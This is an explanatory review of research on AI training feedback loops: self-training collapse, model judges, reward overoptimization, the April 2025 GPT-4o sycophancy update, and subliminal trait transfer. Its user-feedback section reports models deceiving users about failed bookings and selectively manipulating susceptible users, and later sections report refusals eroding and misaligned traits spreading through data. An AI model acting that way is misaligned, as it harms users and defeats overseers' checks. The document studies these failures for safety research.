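The cancellation that Wilson and colleagues found is compatible with the collapse in the longer runs, because training can change the errors. At the start, wrong votes go to different answers on different questions. After a collapse, they all go to the same answer whatever the question, so the errors are as coherent as possible. The sharpening result from He and colleagues doesn't cover this change, because it assumes that each question's initial winner keeps winning.

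Majority voting could spread a single wrong answer, starting with the hardest questions. Suppose that on a set of these questions, the most common wrong answer is different each time and gets 10% of the attempts, while "1" gets 8% on every question. "1" never wins the vote, and the errors are mostly unrelated. If the model drifts so that "1" gets 12%, it wins on every question in the set. Training on those labels then pushes the model towards "1", which makes that answer more common on other questions too.

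Hard questions also gain influence as training proceeds, because the model's attempts at easier questions come to agree and those questions stop contributing. When every attempt at a question is wrong, training on true answers produces no update, but the vote still selects one of the wrong answers as the label. Most of Wilson and colleagues' comparisons leave such questions out. Including them did not measurably change the direction of the average update, but it raised misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75 of the true-answer update. This would fit with training collapsing earlier on DAPO than on the easier MATH problems.

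No study has yet measured error coherence throughout a collapse, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Rahman and colleagues' results give it some support. General-purpose Qwen models tolerated many wrong answers in science when those answers were fixed in advance and so couldn't converge on one answer as the model changed. The same models collapsed when the labels came from their own votes.

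### Stopping before the decline

The reward rises during a collapse, so developers can't rely on a drop in reward to detect one. Early stopping instead uses a small set of questions with known correct answers. The developer tests the model on them at regular intervals, saves each version, and returns to the best one when accuracy starts to fall. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems, for this purpose. Accuracy on their other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so the version chosen this way was close to the best on all of them. With one attempt per problem and an accuracy of 30%, accuracy measured on a set of that size has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a collapse but not to find the exact peak.

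Early stopping preserves the gains but does not extend them. To train for longer, Shafayat and colleagues used only the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either by the model's accuracy or by how strongly its attempts agreed. The second method needs no true answers. Neither version collapsed in three passes through the data, and both reached an accuracy comparable to training on the whole set with true answers. The reward quickly levelled off at around 0.9, so the model had little left to gain from a shortcut. The researchers note that longer training could still cause a collapse.

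They also tried taking all the labels from the starting model's votes before training began. This kept training stable and gave results similar to those of updated votes. However, when Wilson and colleagues examined one update after 20 steps, the starting model's votes produced only 63% of the true-answer update, compared with 98% for the current model's votes, although the two were almost equally accurate (33% and 35% correct). Fixed labels lose some of the useful signal in each step, but they stay the same even if the model starts to converge on a single answer.

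## Ratings from model judges and users

A majority vote can reward only answers that match, such as the solutions to a maths problem. Support replies and essays rarely match exactly, so developers instead train on ratings from people, another model or the model itself. The model then learns to produce responses that the rater scores highly, including those scored highly by mistake.

### From written principles to an updated model

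In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model applies written principles in place of human raters. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022), to make a chatbot less harmful. Applied to the food-delivery assistant, it works as follows:

1. The company writes principles, such as "prefer the reply that tells the customer what will happen next".
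2. The assistant writes two replies to the same message.
3. A judge model reads both replies and a principle, and gives the probability that each reply is the better one.
4. The company trains a reward model on many of these judgements, so that it can score any single reply.
5. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more probable, with a KL penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting point.

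The reward model usually turns preferences into scores through the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If the judge prefers reply A with a probability of 60%, the gap between the two scores is ln 1.5, or about 0.405. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the odds of A by 1.5^(1/β). Two replies that start out equally likely end up at 60% and 40% when β = 1, but at 98% and 2% when β = 0.1. A slight preference in the judge can therefore become something the assistant does almost every time, whether or not the preference reflects quality. When Bai and colleagues let the judge reason before choosing, its judgements were overconfident, so they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

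On some tasks, a single round of training on AI feedback works about as well as training on human feedback. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) found that people preferred summaries from a model trained on AI feedback to those from a baseline without feedback training 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human feedback. The process becomes a loop when the updated model, or a successor trained on its output, judges the next round.

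### A model that grades its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues closed this loop by having one model both write answers and judge them. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples. A model generated the grading examples, and the researchers kept only those that ranked answers as people had.

In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt, graded each answer three times from 0 to 5, and averaged the grades. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair. The next model trained on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other without a separate reward model. The first of these rounds used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

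| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length, characters | Pairs of answers ranked as people ranked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on the seed data | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| After one self-rewarding round | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| After two self-rewarding rounds | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The model improved as a judge as well as a writer, which is the main attraction of the method. But its answers also became more than twice as long, and GPT-4, which judged the comparisons, tends to favour long answers, so length may explain some of the gain. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. The training also relied on other models, with a fixed model writing the new prompts and Anthropic's Claude 2 helping to choose which version to keep in each round. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off.

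Later work gives two reasons why they might. One is that the model stops improving as a judge while it continues to improve as a writer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a remedy called Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own gradings and trains on the better ones. This method, which included a correction for length, raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate from 22.9% to 39.4%. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) gives the other reason, which is that a model's worst answers improve along with its best, so the answers in each training pair differ less and the model learns less from them. Taking the rejected answers from the original model and the preferred ones from a later model gave Llama-3.1-8B a win rate of 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding. For mathematics, *Process-based Self-Rewarding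 Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of a solution instead of whole answers.

These gains came over a handful of rounds, usually on tests graded by another model. They show that self-rewarding can work for longer than it did in the first version, but not that it can continue indefinitely.

### Why a reward model goes out of date

A reward model learns from answers written by one version of the policy (the model in training), and its scores are most reliable for similar answers. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy toward high-scoring answers, including some that the reward model overrates.

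Suppose the quality of replies varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors are independent of quality and equally large. If the company picks the highest-scoring of 16 replies, that reply scores 2.5 above average, but only 1.25 of that is quality and the rest is error. Quality still rises in this example because the errors follow the same bell curve for every reply. In practice, errors tend to get worse as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on, and then quality can fall while the score keeps rising.

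Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters, so that its "true" ratings were available for any answer. They trained other reward models on its ratings and optimised policies against them. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward gained in reinforcement learning roughly followed

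d (a − b ln d),

where a and b depend on the size of the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the true reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 7 (in natural-log units) and falls back to its starting level at about 55. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the true reward available at a given distance. It acted much like stopping early.

To refresh the reward model, a developer collects ratings of the current policy's answers and trains on them. This corrects errors that arose because the reward model had never seen such answers, but not errors that the rater shares. If the assistant learns to write long, formal apologies that the reward model scores 0.9 but customers would score 0.2, new ratings from customers will correct the score. Ratings from a judge that also favors long apologies will instead confirm it and make the new reward model more confident in the error. Yang, Fu and colleagues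 (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that feedback based on less independent evidence is more prone to correlated errors and exploitation, and that policies and evaluators can adapt to one another while performance by outside standards stalls.

A judge can nonetheless improve by training on its own verdicts. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a judge compare the same two replies eight times, then combined its average verdict with the average of its labels from earlier rounds. If five of eight current verdicts favour reply A but three of four past labels favour B, the averages are 0.25 towards A and 0.5 towards B, so B becomes the label. The judge also received a small bonus for explanations that resembled its other explanations. Across five benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 70.9 before training, 71.7 after training on plain majority votes,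 72.5 after training on human labels and 73.5 after training with ConsistRM.

That is a small advantage over human labels. The judge trained on a fixed set of reply pairs, and no policy was being optimized to exploit its weaknesses, so the result doesn't show how reliable such a judge would be inside a feedback loop.

### Judges that favour familiar text

Model judges often favour their own writing. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and the researchers thought their data too limited to establish a bias. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, fine-tuned judges to get better or worse at recognising their own summaries,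 and found that judges favoured their own summaries more strongly when they were better at recognising them.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges also favoured student models trained on data that the judge, or a model from its family, had generated. A developer who uses one model both to write training data and to grade the result may therefore overestimate how much the data helped.

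Some of a model judge's preference for its own answers is deserved, because a strong model's answers are often better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated deserved from undeserved preference in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by using questions with checkable answers. Stronger models were more often right to prefer their own answers, but when their answers were wrong, they were also more likely than weaker models to prefer them. Having the judge reason before deciding reduced this bias towards its own wrong answers.

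In self-rewarding training, the judge model writes every candidate answer, so a general preference for its own work doesn't favour one candidate over another. But Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judge models overrate text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. A judge with this bias steers the model towards its own most typical answers.

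*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies the pure case, in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current model. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best next model is proportional to

pₜ(x) · e^(ln pₜ(x) / β) = pₜ(x)^(1 + 1/β).

At β = 1, each round squares the odds, as repeated sampling at a temperature of 0.5 does. Squaring the odds helps only if the model's most probable answers are its best ones, as with majority votes. A real judge also responds to content, so its preference for predictable text would normally be only part of the reward.

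### Experts and models on research proposals

Checking a model judge requires something to compare it with, which is hardest to find for open-ended work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. This matters for feedback loops because some developers hope to have models do such research and to train them on judgements of it.

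Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers rating each proposal. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. That left 92 pairs, on which other researchers' scores agreed with the label about 77% of the time.

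The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs, and the weakest matched about 41%. Almost none of the models could be distinguished from guessing, since each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. Reversing the order of the two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. More reasoning raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48% to 60%, but Baig and colleagues found no other model that gained from it in both formats they tried.

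Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. Models systematically gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question closely, although the instructions told them not to, and removing the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but this kind of error has high coherence because it pushes every proposal in the same direction. Training on such ratings would produce proposals that answer the question more and more literally.

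Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so on an ordinary pair of proposals there is little expert consensus for a model to match. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models could not search the web. *InsightPro* (2026) reported a more favourable result on 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with experts' at 0.59, and the experts' with one another at 0.57, although on soundness the model agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other. Those ideas came from six systems, so the differences in quality may have been easier to see than among proposals from a single system.

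Experts' preferences are also only a proxy for good research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) instead measured how much compute a model's chosen experiments needed to reach a given result, with a separate agent writing all the code. Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less compute than the best human expert on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A model can evidently choose experiments well when it can learn from the results. Judging proposals before they are run seems to be harder, and *rTaste* (2026) found that agents were worse at choosing among their own proposed experiments than at proposing them.

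### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can supply ratings themselves, in very large numbers and at almost no cost. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

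The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But according to OpenAI's account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Suppose that a reply refusing an invalid refund claim scores 1.0 on the main reward and gets a thumbs-up from 60% of customers, while a flattering reply that takes the customer's side scores 0.8 and gets a thumbs-up from 75%. If the company gives the thumbs-up rate a weight of w and the main reward a weight of 1 − w, the refusal earns the higher total reward as long as w is below about 0.57. Above that, the flattering reply earns more and reinforcement learning favours it, even though the customers and the replies are the same.

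OpenAI's tests before release looked good. Its offline evaluations did not cover sycophancy, and in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic, users seemed to like the new model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter account, reports that the company had told its testers to focus on tone and style. Some of them said the model felt slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because the user data was favourable. The A/B tests could hardly have caught the sycophancy, because they measured the same kind of approval that the update had trained the model to win.

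OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* reports that the rollback took about a day, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its training methods and system prompts. It later said it would block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good.

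The episode is good evidence that user approval can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence about the exact cause. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thought that several changes that had looked beneficial individually may have combined to cause the effect. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes only the thumbs signal.

### Training on simulated users' approval

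In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) set out to isolate the effect of user feedback. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and similar models over repeated rounds on ratings from users simulated by another language model. In each round, the model held conversations with these users, and training favoured the conversations they rated highly. The settings included therapy-style talks and a booking assistant.

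The models learned harmful ways to earn approval. The booking assistant told users that failed reservations had gone through, and the therapy model encouraged harmful habits in users who responded well to encouragement. When only 2% of users would reward manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving normally with the rest.

Such behaviour barely changes the average rating. Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible to manipulation, which raises their approval from 50% to 90% but lowers everyone else's from 70% to 20%. Manipulating everyone would reduce average approval by about 48 percentage points, so training would discourage it. Manipulating only the susceptible users would raise the average by 0.8 points. Training would reward the manipulation in every conversation with those users, but a developer looking at the overall rating would see only a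 small improvement.

Mixing in safety training data or filtering out bad conversations with a model judge sometimes helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation that the judge missed. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to flag the resulting models. The users were simulated, and real people may be harder to read or may notice sooner that a booking does not exist. If users gave their rating after the trip instead of at the end of the chat, lying about the reservation would no longer earn a high rating.

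### Narrower answers after preference training

Preference training also tends to make a model's answers more alike, even when the ratings are sound. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. The models trained with reinforcement learning performed better on unfamiliar inputs, but their answers to the same prompt varied much less.

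Part of this follows from the objective, which concentrates probability on high-reward answers just as repeated curation does. Raters can add to it. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) finds that people's preference data favour familiar text over equally good but less typical text. If the reward contains c times an answer's log-probability under the starting model, the best policy raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + c/β. When β = 0.1, a c of only 0.1 doubles the exponent, which narrows the output among equally good answers as much as halving the temperature would.

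Some of the apparent loss of diversity is not real. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that a preference-trained model often combines in one long answer the points that a base model would spread over several short ones. On questions with several reasonable views, its answers are then more alike, but each includes more of those views. This helps little when a user asks for a story or a name, because a single answer cannot contain the alternatives.

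Developers can also train for variety. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) chooses training pairs in which the preferred answer is good but rare and the rejected one is poor but common. The resulting model invented people with 45.6% more varied attributes and wrote stories that were 74.6% more varied, with about the same quality ratings as standard training. *Verbalized Sampling* needs no training. The user asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. This method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for a single answer.

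That second result implies that the model retains much of the variety but ordinary prompts don't bring it out. Whether the variety reaches the next model depends on which outputs are logged for training. If customer-service agents ask for five draft replies and send one, and the company trains only on the sent replies, the agents' favourites will again displace the other drafts.

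## Whether behavioural traits persist or grow over rounds

Training on a model's outputs can pass on its behavioural traits as well as its knowledge and style. These traits are tendencies such as favouring one animal, flattering users or refusing harmful requests, and they can change while accuracy stays the same. In a loop, a trait might fade, hold steady or grow with each round of training.

### Traits carried by number sequences

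Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues published the finding in *Nature* in April 2026, as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
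2. A filter discards every completion that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The researchers fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining completions. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher and never sees the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

After training, the student names owls more often. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals with the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Code and written reasoning also carried traits, and a misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment. Checking the content of the data cannot prevent this, because the signal is in how often the teacher produces some numbers rather than others.

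### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues explain the transfer by the weights that teacher and student share at the start. Let Δ be the small change in those weights that gave the teacher its trait. On an input x, this changes the teacher's outputs by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) records how sensitive each output is to each weight. Suppose the student takes one small gradient step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs. Its weights change by a multiple of J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ, and the part of that change along Δ is proportional to

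Δᵀ J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ = ‖J(x)Δ‖².

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever x is. A student with different starting weights has a different J(x), so the result can have either sign. The theorem covers only small steps and gives no minimum size for the effect.

A toy example with two weights, a and b, shows how a teacher model can pass a preference to a student through numbers alone. Both weights start at zero in each model. A model's preference for owls is a, and its tendency to write high numbers is a + b. Training the teacher on owls raises its a to 1, which also raises its number tendency to 1. Training the student to copy only the teacher's numbers raises both of its weights equally, to 0.5 each, so it acquires half of the teacher's preference for owls. If the student's preference for owls were a − b, the same training would leave it at zero.

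### The low-rank objection

Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices whose shared dimension is the rank. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and columns, LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a by-product of this method. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The best rank varied by animal, a preference for dolphins never transferred, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. This may be because a student with more trainable weights can match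 the numbers in ways that do not affect the trait. If the toy model had a third weight that affected only the numbers, and did so ten times as strongly, copying the teacher would raise a to only about 0.01.

The effect also depended on the prompt. The 50% result came from testing the student with its training system prompt, the default text that identifies the model as Qwen. With an empty system prompt, the figure was 13%. Switching off the trained addition only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect for cats and eagles.

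In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also found the effect only under low-rank training, but they interpret this as a clue to the mechanism. A steering vector is a direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. The instruction to love an animal acts on the teacher much like such a vector, and the student learns a similar one. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Of the 16 animal preferences they tested on Qwen, four had vectors that couldn't change the base model's preferences, and those four did not transfer at all.

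Training all the weights still installed the vector, but more weakly and less consistently. The low-rank objection therefore gives good reason to doubt that traits commonly spread this way at full scale, but a weaker internal change is still possible. The results on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cannot resolve the question because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Testing a student only for its teacher's trait may also miss what the student inherited. In Zhao and Zhong (2026), *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, a teacher that preferred emerald made its student favour green. In 75.3% of 900 tests, the student's log-probability for some other trait rose more than for the teacher's own.

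### One preference over ten generations

All of these experiments cover a single step. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, extended the chain to ten steps. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that favoured owls, had it generate 30,000 number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those that passed the filter. Each copy then generated the sequences used to train the next. In each of the three chains, only the first model was trained on text about owls.

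| Generation | Answers that mentioned owls | Internal trace, as a share of the first model's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 55.6% | 71–80% |
| 10 | 21.1% | about 58% |

The untrained base model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. The internal trace measures how far a model's activations have moved from the base model's in the direction that owl training produces. To avoid a circular test, the researchers derived this direction from the other two chains. The table gives the trace at one of the model's later layers, and the generation 1 range covers all three chains.

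The toy model predicts that the trait drops sharply at the first step, because the numbers convey only part of what training on the owl text instilled. It then predicts no further decline, since a student at (0.5, 0.5) trains another fresh copy to (0.5, 0.5). The real chains kept losing some of the trait, probably because each student trained on a finite sample and matched it imperfectly. The decline slowed and fits a power law well, with the trait falling by about 7% each time the number of generations doubles. Ten generations are too few to show whether the trait eventually disappears or settles at a low level.

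When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but the internal trace was still 26% to 29% of the first model's. They then took the difference in activations between each of these models and the untrained base model, and added it to the base model. At the strongest setting, the base model mentioned owls in 19% of its answers, even without the system prompt. A behavioural test can miss a trait that would appear under a different prompt.

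These figures come from favourable cases. Eight first-generation teachers, identical except for the random seed, all mentioned owls every time, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains because their teachers had high pass rates. In another chain, where the teacher answered mostly in words and the filter left little to train on, the trait disappeared.

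### Traits that are visible in the text

In most real loops nobody filters the trait out, so it should be more likely to survive. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this with seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy, superstitious optimism and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.) They gave a model a trait, had it answer requests for advice, and trained a fresh copy of the initial model on the answers. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100.

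The traits mostly faded or held steady. With enough examples per round, one trait, a mystical and effusive tone, lasted at least 20 rounds without growing. In a version with free-form documents instead of answers, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification, which Roe and colleagues defined as a rise of at least 15 points by the fourth round or later.

The increases were also sensitive to small changes. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples but declined when it had trained on 26. None of ten repeats of a run that had shown growth, with the same first model but new random seeds, reproduced the growth. When traits did grow, the writing usually got worse, and some models ended up producing little except lucky emojis.

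Continual preference training was the exception. In each round, the researchers used direct preference optimisation to make the current model's answers more likely and the initial model's answers less likely, then started the next round from the updated weights. Traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings, and the answers stayed fairly coherent, although their sentences became much shorter. When each round started from the initial weights instead, the growth mostly disappeared.

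Suppose a model gives an optimistic reply 10% of the time, and each round of training triples the odds of one. If every round restarts from the initial model, the share reaches 25% each time. If every round continues from the last, the share rises to 25%, 50%, 75% and then 90% over four rounds. A company that keeps updating one model on its users' ratings is continuing from the last round, which is one way sycophancy could build up.

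The study used small training sets and only 12 test questions per trait, so it provides only weak evidence about pre-training. Its findings also conflict with an earlier experiment, cited by Roe and colleagues, in which a political bias grew as GPT-2 trained on its own documents.

### Refusals that fade during self-training

Evidence about safety behaviour is less reassuring. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, examined models that generate their own training data. In one method, Absolute Zero, a model repeatedly sets itself coding tasks and then solves them. Every model they tested became gradually less safe on standard benchmarks over 200 training steps. A computer-use agent that generated its own curriculum stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

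Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, measured refusals during 500 steps of self-training, using 520 harmful requests. These are the results for a method that trains models on mathematical problems they generate themselves:

| Model | Refusals at the start | Refusals after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.2% | 72.1% |

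Absolute Zero produced a similar decline. In both cases, the models lost 15 to 20 percentage points within the first 200 steps, while their reasoning scores improved.

Fine-tuning on harmless examples from outside a loop can also lead to harmful behaviour by weakening refusals, because nothing in that training maintains them. Liu and colleagues compared self-training with and without safeguards, but to show that the loop itself matters, they would also have needed a model trained for equally long on problems from outside the loop.

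### A loop that starts from safe answers

A comparison that isolates the loop comes from Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees some extra text, and the student learns to respond as if it had seen that text too. For every token of an answer, training reduces

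KL(p(next token | request, extra text, answer so far) ‖ p(next token | request, answer so far)).

The procedure is recursive if the updated student becomes the teacher for the next update.

The researchers used 20 harmful requests that the starting models refused or answered safely. The extra text was a harmless remark, either "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Showing a remark to the starting model did not make it more compliant. But after several passes through the 20 requests with "Excellent", compliance with 440 unfamiliar harmful requests rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3, both with 14 billion parameters. Compliance was lower, at 47% to 57%, when the student wrote the training answers without seeing the remark.

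Two comparison runs did not show the effect. In one, the researchers fine-tuned the starting models on the 20 safe answers from the first round, and compliance fell slightly. In the other, they kept the teacher fixed at its starting weights, and compliance did not rise. The misalignment therefore depended on updating the teacher, although the second run also reused the same 20 answers instead of generating new ones. A run with a fixed teacher that wrote new answers each time would separate the effects of these two changes.

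Scores on grade-school mathematics and instruction following did not decline, so a developer who checked only general abilities would have seen nothing wrong. Every run trained all the weights, so the low-rank objection to subliminal learning does not apply to these runs.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the remark slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens, and that recursion compounds the change. Suppose a model refuses 99% of the time and each round multiplies the odds of refusal by 0.7. With a fixed teacher, the student's refusal rate settles at 98.6%. If the teacher is updated each round, the rate falls to 74% after ten rounds and 7% after twenty. The measurements support part of this explanation, because the models diverged most from their starting point in the first few tokens. But the explanation doesn't show why a remark that left the starting model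 equally safe or safer pushes later models towards compliance.

The result held in some more realistic settings. Qwen3's compliance rose to as much as 64% when simulated users praised the refusals. Harmless requests also raised compliance when the researchers selected them for their predicted effect on safety, but not when they were chosen at random. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, the increase grew with model size.

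The main figures are peaks, because the researchers tested each model at the point where harmful behaviour was strongest on a validation set, after excluding versions that produced too much broken text. Longer training eventually made the outputs degenerate. The extra text also matters, since "Do not help with my request" did not increase compliance. *EOPSA* (2026) uses self-distillation to make reasoning models safer by giving the teacher guidelines about refusal.

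### Inheritance, forgetting and amplification

A model can acquire a bad disposition in a loop because it inherits the disposition from a teacher, because it forgets earlier safety training, or because the loop amplifies a small shift. The table shows what each explanation predicts when an experimenter changes one part of the loop.

| Change | Inheritance | Forgetting | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
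| Start with a teacher that lacks the trait | No trait appears | Safety still declines | A small shift can still grow |
| Train equally long on outside data | No trait appears | Safety still declines | No growth |
| Keep the teacher fixed | The trait still transfers | Safety still declines | Growth stops |

The results from the owl chains are consistent with inheritance. Vo and colleagues ran a control in which the first model had no owl training, and its descendants showed essentially no internal trace of the preference. Each generation also started from fresh weights, so the preference could only pass through the number sequences.

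Forgetting is the most likely explanation for the falling refusal rates that Liu and colleagues measured. The starting models refused almost everything, which left little harmful behaviour to inherit, and the decline levelled off instead of accelerating. This explanation is weaker for some of the Absolute Zero models that Shao and colleagues tested, because those models started from base models, which usually have little safety training to lose. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) reports that self-distillation does not automatically protect earlier skills, even when a model trains on its own answers.

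The best evidence for amplification is that growth stopped or mostly stopped when researchers prevented changes from accumulating in the model, either by keeping the teacher fixed or by restarting preference training each round. The self-distillation runs are also evidence against simple forgetting, since continued training on the same safe answers left refusals intact.

One of Shao and colleagues' results fits none of the three explanations well. They had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarise strategies from its past coding tasks, then gave it those notes while it handled harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Its weights had not changed, so it could not have forgotten anything in the usual sense, and deleting the notes would presumably restore its refusals.

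### Anchoring safety during training

If forgetting is the problem, a developer can try to limit changes to the relevant part of the model. Liu and colleagues identified a "safety circuit", a set of internal features that contribute to refusals and make up less than 2% of all features. When they switched these features off in the Llama model, refusals fell from 96% to 49%, while changing random features had no consistent effect. They then penalised changes in the circuit's activity during self-training. Refusals stayed above 95%, and the models' reasoning improved about as much as without the penalty. Rewarding safe answers through a separate reward model preserved less safety and reduced the reasoning gains.

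The anchor can also make a model too cautious. The researchers report only that refusals of ordinary requests stayed below 18% at their recommended strength, which could mean refusing one harmless request in six. They also give that strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, and the difference matters because weak penalties did not preserve safety in their test on the Llama model.

Liu and colleagues identify the circuit once and assume that it stays relevant throughout training. *SafeEvo* (2026) casts doubt on this assumption, finding that refusal circuits drift gradually during safety training and that a model can have several working ones. An anchor might therefore preserve a circuit that the model no longer uses.

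A similar penalty can limit how much of a trait a student model inherits when the developer knows which trait to look for. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a student on number sequences from a misaligned teacher and penalised movement along a known trait's direction. The student gave misaligned answers 6.5% of the time, compared with 29.6% after ordinary training, and lost little accuracy on the number task.

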